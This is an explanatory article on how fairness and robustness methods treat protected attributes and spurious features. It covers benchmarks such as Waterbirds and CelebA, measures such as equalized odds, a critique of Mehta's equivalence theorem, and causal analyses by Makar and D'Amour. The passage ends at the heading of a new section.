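# Applying fairness methods to the wrong attribute: how protected attributes and spurious features get confused, and the harm that follows

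## What are protected attributes and spurious features, and why do the same methods treat both?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "will repay" to a loan application or "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Developers train it on examples that already have labels. A classifier that is right most of the time can still be repeatedly wrong about one kind of case, and two fields of research study such failures. Algorithmic fairness deals with errors and refusals that affect groups protected by law or ethics, while robustness research deals with classifiers that rely on a misleading cue in their training data and fail once the cue is gone. The two fields have different motives but share a notation and many of their statistics and algorithms.

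Nearly all of those algorithms need an attribute, which is a column in the data that records which group each person belongs to or whether the cue is present in each example. Somebody has to choose that column and fill it in. Attribute misidentification means giving the algorithm the wrong attribute, the wrong role for an attribute, or wrong group labels. The algorithm still runs normally when this happens.

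### Protected attributes, spurious features and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which law or ethics forbids unjustified differences in treatment. Suppose most of a firm's successful past employees were men. A hiring model fitted to the firm's records may use sex, or traces of it in a CV, to predict success, and its predictions may even be accurate on those records. That still doesn't justify rejecting a qualified woman, because protection governs how people are treated, whether or not the attribute predicts anything.

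A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but people who understand the task judge it irrelevant, and its link to the label may vanish elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of disease. If one hospital treats more pneumonia than another, its token predicts pneumonia in the pooled data and may predict nothing at a third hospital. Anyone with the data can check the correlation, but whether the feature is irrelevant is a judgement. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025), for instance, requires a spurious attribute to be causally irrelevant to the label, which training data alone cannot establish, and researchers disagree about which attributes qualify.

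A proxy is a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded attribute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* that US auto lenders and other non-mortgage lenders generally may not collect their customers' race or ethnicity. To compare groups, the agency combined each borrower's surname and place of residence into a probability of belonging to each group, as described step by step in its *proxy methodology*. The legal use for such estimates has since narrowed. A rule in force since July 2026 removes disparate impact (liability for unequal results regardless of intent) from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

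An attribute can be both protected and spurious, because protection limits what a decision-maker may do, while spuriousness describes the attribute's relationship to the label. A protected attribute can also be informative, as sex is for many medical diagnoses.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers usually test these methods on two image datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbird. The attribute is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background.

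Crossing label with background gives four groups of very unequal size: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists these counts with the names of the birds and the backgrounds exchanged, which doesn't affect an algorithm that uses only the division into groups.) In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a classifier that has learned to recognise water does badly. The background is clearly spurious here because the experimenters created the correlation.

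CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits that *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced. Its "Male" column records gender as it appears in a photograph, which may differ from how the person identifies. Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender as "the spurious attribute". In the 162,770 training images, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 images.

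Gender is a protected attribute under most anti-discrimination law, but in CelebA it serves as the spurious feature, as the background does in Waterbirds. This usage is routine. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (2025), which argues that several kinds of bias are mathematically equivalent, lists CelebA with Waterbirds as a standard benchmark for spurious correlations and discusses protected groups under a separate heading. In CivilComments, another benchmark in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether the comment mentions any of eight identities, including female, black, Muslim and LGBT. Two of the four benchmarks in that comparison therefore use demographic information as the spurious feature.

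This does little harm when the label is hair colour, since the sex of the person in a portrait should not affect whether the hair counts as blond. But a good score on CelebA is easily mistaken for evidence about protected attributes in general, including in tasks where sex helps predict the label.

### Three measures on one table

Y is the true label, Ŷ is the prediction and A is the attribute, each coded 0 or 1. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds to replace the older criterion of demographic parity. Robustness research usually measures worst-group accuracy.

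- Demographic parity: predictions are independent of group membership, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equalized odds: predictions are independent of group membership among people with the same true label, so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for both values of y.
- Worst-group accuracy: the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, that is, the smallest value of P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y) over all combinations of a and y.

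The following invented figures describe a lender's decisions on 200 applicants.

| Attribute | True label | Applicants | Approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | Repays (Y = 1) | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| A = 0 | Defaults (Y = 0) | 40 | 8 | 80% |
| A = 1 | Repays (Y = 1) | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| A = 1 | Defaults (Y = 0) | 80 | 4 | 95% |

The classifier makes 28 mistakes on 200 applicants, so its accuracy is 86%. It approves 62 of the 100 applicants with A = 0 and 14 of the 100 with A = 1, a demographic parity gap of 48 percentage points. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 90% of those with A = 0 and 50% of those with A = 1. Among applicants who would default, it approves 20% and 5%, respectively. These gaps of 40 and 15 percentage points violate equalized odds. Worst-group accuracy is 50%, which is the accuracy for applicants with A = 1 who would repay.

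A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on another. A perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds and reach a worst-group accuracy of 100%, but it would approve 60% of one group and 20% of the other, violating demographic parity by 40 points. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly for this reason. They also point out that it lets a lender choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the lender approves the same percentage of each. A classifier that refuses everybody satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

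Now suppose that A = 0 means a water background and Y = 1 means a waterbird. Every figure above stays the same. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of Y, A and Ŷ. They proved that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that have different causal structures and may call for different verdicts on fairness. Worst-group accuracy is also oblivious, so it is easy to apply to both spurious features and protected attributes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that worst-group accuracy can also serve as a measure of fairness, and that gaps between groups are especially concerning when sensitive attributes define the groups.

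### How the four families of method work

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss, a numerical penalty for error, over all training examples, so large groups dominate the result. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary training reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA. The four families of method described below all try to close such gaps. Fairness interventions are changes to data, training or outputs that aim to reduce differences between groups. The methods count as fairness interventions when A is a protected attribute, but researchers call the same procedures robustness methods when A is a background or a metal token.

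**Data balancing** changes the training data so that the attribute and the label are no longer correlated. Subsampling discards examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In the lending table, that leaves 20 applicants in each row, 80 in all, and half of each attribute group repays. Reweighting keeps every example but weights each one in inverse proportion to the size of its group, so a repaying applicant with A = 1 gets a weight of 2.5 and a defaulting one gets 0.625. Subsampling can work well even when it discards most of the data. On Waterbirds, it keeps only 224 of 4,795 training images, yet across four benchmarks Idrissi and colleagues measured an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8% with subsampling, compared with 73.5% with ordinary training and 80.5% with group DRO.

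**Group DRO**, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. If L(θ, g) is the average loss in group g of a model with parameters θ, the method looks for the θ that minimises the largest L(θ, g). During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and uses these weights to scale each update to the model. For example, a lending classifier that errs on 20% of applicants in every row makes 40 mistakes, while the classifier in the table makes 28. The first classifier is therefore worse on average error, but it is better on worst-row error, with a rate of 20% against 50%.

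Group DRO can fail with large neural networks because they can fit every training example. Once they do, the loss is close to zero in all groups, and the algorithm has almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, where group DRO under standard settings reached 41.1% accuracy in the worst group, no better than ordinary training. After they added a strong penalty on large model parameters, which prevents a perfect fit, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

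**Invariance penalties** add a second term to the average loss, equal to λ times a measure of how much the model's behaviour varies with A. This can be measured in the model's predictions or in its internal representation, the numbers a network computes from an input before it makes a prediction. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) describe several versions in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. CORAL aligns the mean and covariance of the representation across groups. Adversarial methods train a second network to predict the group from the representation, and train the first network to make that prediction fail. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn a representation for which the same final classifier works best in every group.

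The choice of penalty can determine which classifier is selected. Suppose the lender uses the error rate as its loss and penalises the gap in approval rates with λ = 2. A perfect classifier then scores 0 + 2 × 0.40 = 0.80, while refusing every applicant scores 0.40 + 0 = 0.40. Lower scores are better, so the lender would refuse everyone. Penalising gaps only among people with the same true label avoids this problem, because a perfect classifier has no such gaps. The right penalty for a task depends on how the attribute and the label came to be related.

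**Feature removal** deletes the attribute or whatever carries it. In a spreadsheet, this can mean dropping a column. Hardt and colleagues call this policy "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective because a model can often recover the attribute from other columns. With photographs, a developer can crop out the background or try to split the model's internal representation into a part that carries the cue and a part that carries the content. Ye and colleagues describe a design that extracts the two parts with separate encoders. Both approaches require the developer to decide first what counts as cue and what counts as content.

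All four families take the attribute as an input, and researchers often complain about the expense of supplying it. *FairDropout* (2025) notes that most methods against spurious correlations assume group annotations, which require expertise and become prohibitively expensive for large datasets. Some methods train without these annotations. Just Train Twice, for example, first fits a crude model, then trains again with extra copies of the examples that model got wrong. But Idrissi and colleagues found that all seven methods in their comparison needed attribute labels in a validation set, the held-out data on which developers choose settings. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points.

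More recent methods still need someone to define the groups. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a 2023 comparison over 12 datasets in which deep feature reweighting had the highest average worst-group accuracy among 17 methods. That technique retrains only the last layer of a network, usually on data balanced by group, and it does not test whether the chosen groups are the right ones.

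### Two senses of "domain"

The attribute column need not describe people or backgrounds at all. Zhang and colleagues ran eight training algorithms, group DRO and IRM among them, on intensive-care records from four regions and chest X-rays from four sites, with the region or site in the place of the group. "Domain" in this literature means a place or population from which data come, and domain generalization means training on several domains in order to perform well in one the model has never seen. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Creager and colleagues showing that IRM can directly optimise a fairness criterion, group sufficiency, if the developer enters the protected attribute where the domain would normally go. (Group sufficiency requires a given score to mean the same chance of the outcome in every group.)

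"Domain" can also mean a kind of bias problem, such as unfairness to a protected group or reliance on a spurious feature. A researcher who takes a method developed on the backgrounds of bird photos and applies it to patients' sex has crossed domains in this sense, even if every patient comes from one hospital. If a hospital uses a fairness-corrected model from another country, the geographical domain changes but the attribute stays the same.

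### Three ways to get the attribute wrong

A developer can treat a spurious feature as if it were protected. For example, a hospital group might notice that its pneumonia classifier returns more positive results on X-rays with a metal token, and impose demographic parity between images with and without one. If the token marks a site with sicker patients, the classifier can equalize the rates only by missing cases at that site or raising false alarms at the others. Fairness doesn't require equal rates for images with and without a token. And because the group used the token as the attribute, it doesn't check whether error rates differ between men and women or between ethnic groups.

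A developer can also treat a protected attribute as if it were spurious. Suppose a model interprets a blood test whose normal range differs between men and women. If the developer removes all information about sex, the model has to apply one range to everybody, and it will tend to miss disease in one sex and raise false alarms in the other. The CelebA convention makes this mistake easy because researchers who follow it get used to treating sex as something to remove.

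A developer can also choose the right attribute but work with wrong labels or unsuitable categories. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) reports that when two annotators labeled faces independently, only 12 of 40 common attributes reached 95% consistency. CelebA contains 5,068 duplicate appearances of faces, and the number with contradictory values ranged from 10 to 860 depending on the attribute. Categories can be unsuitable even when each label is accurate. The version of CivilComments that Idrissi and colleagues used merges all eight identities into one yes-or-no column, so the group results would not show whether a model did badly on comments that mention Muslims and well on comments that mention Christians.

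The harm from using the wrong column depends on how closely it correlates with the right one. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with "Wearing Lipstick" in place of "Male", and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses and smiling. They used these five attributes to define the mitigation groups, which are used to change the model, but measured the result on the original four evaluation groups: blond and dark-haired men and women. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender column and 37.8% under ordinary training. This is a favourable case, because lipstick correlates closely with gender in celebrity portraits and the researchers had the gender column to check against. A developer with only the lipstick column would have had to measure the result on lipstick groups too, and could not have seen the 7.8-point loss.

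## When can a method built for one kind of bias be used on another?

In the lipstick experiment, the researchers changed the attribute but kept the task. Other researchers have proposed going further and reusing work on one kind of bias for another kind. The simplest approach is to reuse the training procedure on new data with a new attribute column. More ambitious approaches use measurements on one problem to predict accuracy on another, or reuse an already trained model. The evidence for reusing the training procedure is much stronger.

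### The case for exchanging methods

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) includes a table of correspondences between fairness and domain generalization. Each row is a statistic that some method equalizes or optimizes across the values of a variable e, which is the protected group in fairness research and the domain in domain generalization. For example, equalized odds shares a row with a domain generalization method that equalizes predictions among examples with the same label. Researchers already commonly borrowed methods in this way. Early work on fair representations used penalties from research on adapting models to new populations.

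The team tested the idea on Adult, a set of 48,842 US census records from 1994 used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled the records so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in the training data, and reversed those figures in the test data. Ordinary training reached 31.1% accuracy on the test data. A fairness method that gives extra weight to examples the model predicts poorly reached 61.3%. The team's own method, which infers groups from a first model's mistakes and then penalises variation between them, reached 78.8%. All three figures are optimistic because the researchers used test results to help choose settings, but the order of the methods is still informative.

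Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, applied IRM, a method from domain generalization, to classifying toxic comments. They built two training sets, in which 80% and 90% of the comments about a given identity were toxic, and a test set in which 10% were. For comments about Black people, IRM raised test accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% and cut the average equalized odds gap from 49.6 to 29.8 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy by about five points on data that resembled the training sets. For comments about neurodiverse people, it did not improve test accuracy.

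Adragna and colleagues then looked for the feature that IRM had used in place of identity. They represented each comment by either the sum of its word vectors, which grows with comment length, or the average, which doesn't. With the average, IRM's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, so comment length was the most likely explanation for its success. Length doesn't make a comment toxic, and they expected the model to do worse on Twitter, which limits length. The borrowed method had made the classifier fairer by the chosen measure, but the classifier still relied on an unreliable cue.

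Theoretical work also supports using methods built for one kind of bias on the other, under certain conditions. Mukherjee, Petersen and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, show that requiring similar predictions for similar people can improve accuracy on new data. Their result assumes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label does not. Li and Zhang (2024), in *FAIRM*, treat protected groups as environments and prove that one procedure can give accurate predictions in unseen environments and scores that mean the same thing in each of them. Their proof requires training environments diverse enough to expose every unstable feature. Vincent and Nyalala (2026), in *Unifying Perspectives on Learning Biases*, argue more generally that spurious correlations are often a common cause of unfairness,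 fragility and poor generalization.

### Mehta's equivalence framework

Sushant Mehta made the ambitious claim in November 2025, in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*. Mehta measures the bias of a model f on a data distribution D as

B(f; D) = I(Ŷ; A | Y).

The right-hand side is conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning the attribute A reduces uncertainty about the prediction when the true label is already known. It is zero exactly when the predictions satisfy equalized odds. For the lending classifier in the previous section, it is 0.12 bits among applicants who would repay, 0.04 among those who would default, and 0.07 overall. Mehta interprets this quantity as unfairness when A is a protected attribute and as reliance on a shortcut when A is a spurious feature.

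The central theorem applies to two overlapping problems that have the same space of possible inputs and the same labels but different attributes. For each label, the overlap is the share of probability that both problems assign to the same inputs, and η is the smaller of the two overlaps. If a model's bias on the two problems differs by at most ε, its worst-group accuracy differs by at most a multiple of √ε/η. Mehta puts the minimum acceptable η at about 0.2.

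A corollary converts the strength of a spurious correlation into an imbalance between groups. Let α = P(A = 1 | Y = 1) − P(A = 1 | Y = 0), and let r be the ratio of Y = 1 examples to Y = 0 examples among those with A = 1. When the two labels are equally common, the claimed equivalence is r ≈ (1 + α)/(1 − α). Otherwise, the right-hand side also includes the label ratio, P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0).

Mehta tested six pairs of problems and reported that the predicted difference in worst-group accuracy was within one point of the observed difference for every pair. Mehta also trained models on a source problem, applied them directly to a target that is equivalent under the theory, and measured worst-group accuracy on the target. The datasets include ColoredMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label during training, and another with a 10:1 imbalance.

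| Source and target | Method | Transferred | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds to ColoredMNIST | Group DRO | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Waterbirds to ColoredMNIST | Deep feature reweighting | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| CelebA to Adult | Group DRO | 77.8% | 79.1% |
| CelebA to Adult | Deep feature reweighting | 78.9% | 80.4% |
| ColoredMNIST to 10:1 imbalance | Group DRO | 68.7% | 70.1% |
| ColoredMNIST to 10:1 imbalance | Deep feature reweighting | 70.3% | 71.5% |

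Transfer lowers worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average. Since ordinary training reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy on Adult, a model carried over from celebrity portraits would keep most of the benefit of group DRO. If these results held up, a developer could take the best tools developed for one kind of bias and apply them to another.

Mehta warns that the equivalence assumes the developer has specified the attribute correctly, and that labelling a spurious feature as protected could lead to transfers "potentially amplifying rather than mitigating bias". Mehta also excludes cases in which the supposedly spurious feature is a cause of the label. None of the experiments tests either situation, since they all use the attribute that the benchmark supplies.

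### Equal bias does not imply equal accuracy

The theorem fails at ε = 0, the easiest case to check. There it implies that a model with the same bias on two problems must have the same worst-group accuracy on both, but a perfect classifier has zero bias, and so does one that makes frequent errors at the same rate in every group.

A lender approves everyone who passes a credit check. In Northtown, where the attribute is sex, everyone who would repay passes and everyone who would default fails. In Southtown, where the attribute is age group, the check is wrong for 30% of applicants in every combination of label and attribute. The lender's rule satisfies equalized odds in both towns, so B is zero in both and ε is zero. Among applicants who would repay, 100% pass in Northtown and 70% in Southtown, so the two distributions share 0.7 of their probability. The same holds for applicants who would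 default, so η = 0.7, far above the threshold. According to the theorem, worst-group accuracy should be the same in both towns, but it is 100% in Northtown and 70% in Southtown. Assuming a smooth loss doesn't fix the problem, because a model that outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of yes and no has a finite, well-behaved loss in both towns.

One error in the proof is that it uses Fano's inequality to derive a maximum error rate. Fano's inequality is a standard result that gives a minimum. If predictions leave a lot of uncertainty about the label, the classifier must be wrong fairly often. Mehta claims it shows that worst-group error is at most (H(Y | A) + B)/log 2, where H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known, but the inequality does not imply this. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the attribute and label agree in 95% of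 examples of each label. Then H(Y | A) is 0.286 bits and log 2 is 1 bit. A classifier that errs at random on 40% of every group has B = 0, so Mehta's bound would cap its error at 28.6% when its actual error is 40%.

The proof also bounds the difference between the losses on the two problems by an expression that depends on the overlap, then replaces that expression with one that shrinks with the difference in bias. Mehta cites the data processing inequality for this step, but that inequality only limits how much information survives a calculation. The two towns show that it doesn't tie the size of a model's losses to the difference in bias.

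A small B does guarantee the weaker property that, among people with the same true label, accuracy is similar across groups unless one of the groups is very small. B therefore measures the gap in accuracy between groups, not how high the accuracy is.

### What the imbalance formula and the experiments add

The corollary also fails as a prediction, because its formula only describes a single dataset in two ways. Suppose that the labels are equally common and that A matches Y equally often for both labels. With α = 0.9, 95% of the examples with Y = 1 have A = 1, and so do 5% of the examples with Y = 0. Counting the examples with A = 1 gives r = 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the formula gives (1 + α)/(1 − α) = 1.9/0.1 = 19. The two results agree because (1 + α)/2 is the 95% and (1 − α)/2 is the 5%. The formula doesn't include a model or its accuracy, and it doesn't describe a second dataset.

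When the data aren't symmetric, the formula is usually wrong even as a description. In the CelebA training images, with A = 1 for women and Y = 1 for blond hair, there are about 0.32 blond women for each dark-haired woman, but the formula gives about 0.44. Mehta's own experiments also depart from the formula. One of the six pairs matches ColoredMNIST at α = 0.95 with a 10:1 imbalance, but the formula gives 39:1 at that α.

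The reported transfers raise a more basic difficulty, because the theorem requires both problems to share a feature space. CelebA inputs are photographs and Adult inputs are rows of census answers, so their overlap is zero unless somebody first converts them to a common format, and Mehta describes no conversion. Mehta nevertheless states that transfer needs only forward passes, meaning that the trained network processes the new inputs without further training. A network trained on portraits cannot process a person's occupation and years of schooling. If Mehta instead transferred the training procedure or its settings, the results are plausible but ordinary, since group DRO already runs on any dataset with a group column.

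The figures are also hard to reconcile. Mehta reports an observed difference of 5.1 points between CelebA and CivilComments, but in the paper's main results, worst-group accuracy on those datasets differs by 10.1 points under ordinary training and by 11.7 points under each of the three other methods listed. The reported difference between CelebA and Adult is 3.7 points, but ordinary training scored 47.2% on one and 71.2% on the other, a difference of 24 points. The transfer results are therefore weak evidence that different kinds of bias are equivalent.

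### Equalized odds and stable risk

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction*, make a more limited claim and prove it. They study what happens to one model on a single task when the link between attribute and label changes. Their example is a classifier that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the protected attribute. The task is anti-causal, meaning the label helps cause the input. Here, pneumonia changes how the lungs look on the X-ray.

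They make four assumptions.

- Disease and sex both affect the X-ray.
- Disease and sex are correlated in the data, but neither causes the other. The correlation might come from where the hospital collected its images.
- Disease affects the X-ray only through certain features, X*, and those features can be recovered from the image.
- Every combination of disease and sex that will occur in use also occurs in the training data.

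The target populations differ from the training population only in P(A | Y), the proportion of women among patients with pneumonia and among healthy patients. The overall rate of pneumonia and the appearance of X-rays from patients of a given sex and disease status stay the same. A model is risk invariant if its average loss, or risk, is the same in all these populations. Makar and D'Amour prove that a model that satisfies equalized odds is risk invariant. They apply equalized odds to the full distribution of the model's scores, which is stricter than applying it to yes-or-no predictions.

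The proof takes three steps. Let R(a, y) be the model's average loss on patients with attribute a and label y. These four numbers are the same in every target population, because X-rays from each kind of patient look the same everywhere. The total risk in a target population is their weighted average:

Risk = Σ P(Y = y) × [P(A = 0 | Y = y) × R(0, y) + P(A = 1 | Y = y) × R(1, y)], summed over y = 0 and y = 1.

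Equalized odds makes R(0, y) equal to R(1, y) for each label. Because the two weights inside the brackets add up to one, changing them then has no effect on the total.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 30% of patients in every population have pneumonia, and that in the training data 90% of the patients with pneumonia are women and 90% of the healthy patients are men. A model that misses 20% of pneumonia cases and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy patients, in both sexes, has an error rate of 13% in every target population. A model that relies on sex might miss 10% of the women with pneumonia and 40% of the men, and raise false alarms for 30% of healthy women and 5% of healthy men. Its error rate is about 9% in the training population, so a developer who tested only on that population would prefer it. But its error rate rises to about 30% where 90% of the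 patients with pneumonia are men and 90% of the healthy patients are women.

A risk-invariant model can still have high risk. For example, a model that gives every patient the same score is risk invariant. Makar and D'Amour show that the risk-invariant model with the lowest risk predicts disease from X* alone, and that this model satisfies equalized odds. Fairness therefore reduces performance in the training population, where using sex as a clue helps, but it doesn't conflict with getting the best performance that holds when the correlation changes. For yes-or-no predictions scored by error rate, every risk-invariant model satisfies equalized odds, because risk can be the same for every choice of P(A | Y) only if the error rates are equal for men and women within each label.

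Demographic parity conflicts with this best model whenever disease and sex are correlated. In the invented training population above, 79% of the women and 5% of the men have pneumonia, so a good detector will flag many more women. But in some causal tasks, demographic parity is compatible with robustness, so the right penalty depends on the causal structure.

The assumptions exclude many real tasks. Makar and D'Amour give the example of heart conditions, which look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults. A model that ignored age would lose information it needs to recognise the disease. They consider the assumptions plausible for pneumonia because its appearance on an X-ray interacts little with sex.

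### The pneumonia experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested their results on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept 21,232 studies in which the patient either definitely had pneumonia or had no abnormal finding. They then discarded healthy women from the training data until, as in the example above, 30% of patients had pneumonia, women made up 90% of those patients, and men made up 90% of the healthy ones. They tested on six populations in which the 90% figure ranged from 10% to 95%.

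They compared ordinary training with three penalties on the difference between the network's internal representations of men and women. The first penalises any overall difference, which encourages demographic parity. The second penalises differences between men and women with the same label, which encourages equalized odds directly. The third reweights the data so that disease and sex are no longer correlated, then penalises the overall difference. Each patient's weight is P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A), where Y is the disease label and A is sex. With these proportions, a man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6, a healthy woman 3.4, a healthy man 0.73 and a woman with pneumonia 0.38.

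Ordinary training performed best in the training population, but its performance fell quickly as the correlation weakened or reversed. Across the models, smaller violations of equalized odds were associated with more stable risk, as the theorem predicts, but smaller violations of demographic parity were not. The model trained towards demographic parity had learned to use sex in the opposite direction.

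Makar and D'Amour presented these results as graphs. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022) ran nearly the same experiment and reported numerical results in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5.

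| Method | Test data with the training correlation | Test data without the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Penalty towards demographic parity | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty towards equalized odds | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

Reweighting with a penalty gave the best result once the correlation was gone. The penalty towards equalized odds lost the least, only 0.02, but it started from a lower score. Makar and D'Amour attribute its weakness to small samples. They trained on batches of 64 images, and a batch with their proportions contains about two men with pneumonia, too few to compare reliably with the women. The figures for ordinary training call for some caution because they come from five repetitions with standard errors above 0.06, and the low score of 0.71 on familiar data disagrees with the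 graphs, which show ordinary training doing best on that data.

The two papers use the same images, the same correlation and the same reweighting method. Makar and D'Amour call sex a protected attribute, while Makar and colleagues call it a shortcut. The method works for both fairness and robustness here because sex is both a protected attribute and a shortcut. The researchers knew the correlation was spurious because they had created it by removing healthy women from the data.

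### Why the calculations cannot reveal a wrong attribute

A developer who enters the wrong column cannot detect the mistake from any of these quantities, because an irrelevant column produces better scores than the right one. Suppose a software error replaces the lender's attribute column with coin flips. Apart from chance variation, I(Ŷ; A | Y) falls from 0.07 bits to zero, α is zero, every reweighting factor is one, and the classifier satisfies equalized odds. By Makar and D'Amour's theorem, its risk is also invariant, and the lender's losses will indeed not change if the coin starts to land differently. The lender still refuses half of the disadvantaged applicants who would repay.

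A relevant column can produce worse fairness scores for a legitimate reason. Suppose that an X-ray model detects 95% of pneumonia cases with heavy clouding in the lungs and 60% of cases with faint clouding, and that the two kinds are equally common. If a developer enters clouding as the attribute, the conditional mutual information among patients with pneumonia is 0.14 bits, compared with 0.12 bits for the lending classifier among applicants who would repay. The gap in detection exists because severe disease is easier to see, and the quickest way to close it is to miss more of the severe cases. Experiments that used the wrong groups show similar damage in trained models.

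Creager and colleagues infer the groups from the data, but their method works only if ordinary training produces a model that relies on the spurious feature. The method looks for groups in which that model's predictions relate differently to the labels, then trains a final model to ignore whatever the first one relied on. On ColoredMNIST, flipping 25% of the labels at random makes shape a less reliable guide than colour in the training data. Ordinary training therefore learns colour and scores 13.8% on test data where the colours are reversed, while using the inferred groups raises accuracy to 68.4%. When fewer than 10% of the labels are flipped, ordinary training learns shape, which is the right feature, and the method fails because it cannot distinguish a model that relies on colour from one that relies on shape.

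Using a method on another kind of bias requires a judgement about what the attribute means for the task. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness and machine learning, treats the choice of groups as a normative question. Makar and colleagues acknowledge that their method for shortcuts works only if someone names the shortcut beforehand. They suggest finding candidates with tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. They write that deciding which candidate to exclude "requires judgment about the problem domain".

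## Why does causal structure decide whether the method works?

A developer who has identified the right attribute still has to choose a penalty, and the right penalty can change when only the label changes. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) trained models on Amazon reviews of clothing and shoes. One model predicted whether readers had voted a review helpful, and the other whether the product had the category tag "Clothing". The attribute in both tasks was whether the reviewer gave a high or a low star rating, as a stand-in for sentiment. The helpfulness model was most robust with a penalty towards demographic parity. The category model needed a penalty towards equalized odds, and the demographic parity penalty made it more sensitive to sentiment.

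The two tasks differ in whether the text helps cause the label or the label helps cause the text. Readers vote on a review's helpfulness after reading it, so the text helps cause the helpfulness label. The product existed before anyone reviewed it, so its category helps cause the text.

### Causal graphs and the parts of an input

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Two variables can be associated even when neither causes the other, because a hidden common cause, or confounder, influences both. The way data are selected can also create an association. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset that includes only movies with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror movies do, genre and rating become associated in the data.

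In the causal graph for review helpfulness, a causal task, sentiment affects the text and the text affects the votes. Product type is a hidden common cause of sentiment and votes. For example, people who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also vote "helpful" more readily. Sentiment then predicts votes even if it doesn't make a review more useful.

Recognising animals in photographs is an anti-causal task. In its causal graph, the animal and the landscape each have an arrow to the pixels. The place where the photograph was taken is a common cause of the animal and the landscape, so snow predicts polar bears.

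Veitch and colleagues divide the input into three parts according to their causal links with the attribute and the label.

- The untouched part has a causal link to the label, but the attribute does not affect it. In a photograph, this is the shape of the animal. In a review, it might be the topic.
- The attribute-only part reflects the attribute and has no causal link to the label, like the snow behind a bear.
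- The entangled part has causal links to both. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give the example of a bear's fur colour, which depends on where the bear lives. In reviews, enthusiasm may lead people to write at greater length, which helps readers.

The untouched part of the input corresponds to the features X* in Makar and D'Amour's theorem. It is rarely a separate column in the data. Developers usually have only raw pixels or words, so the model has to learn during training to separate the untouched part from the rest.

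### The condition that each graph implies

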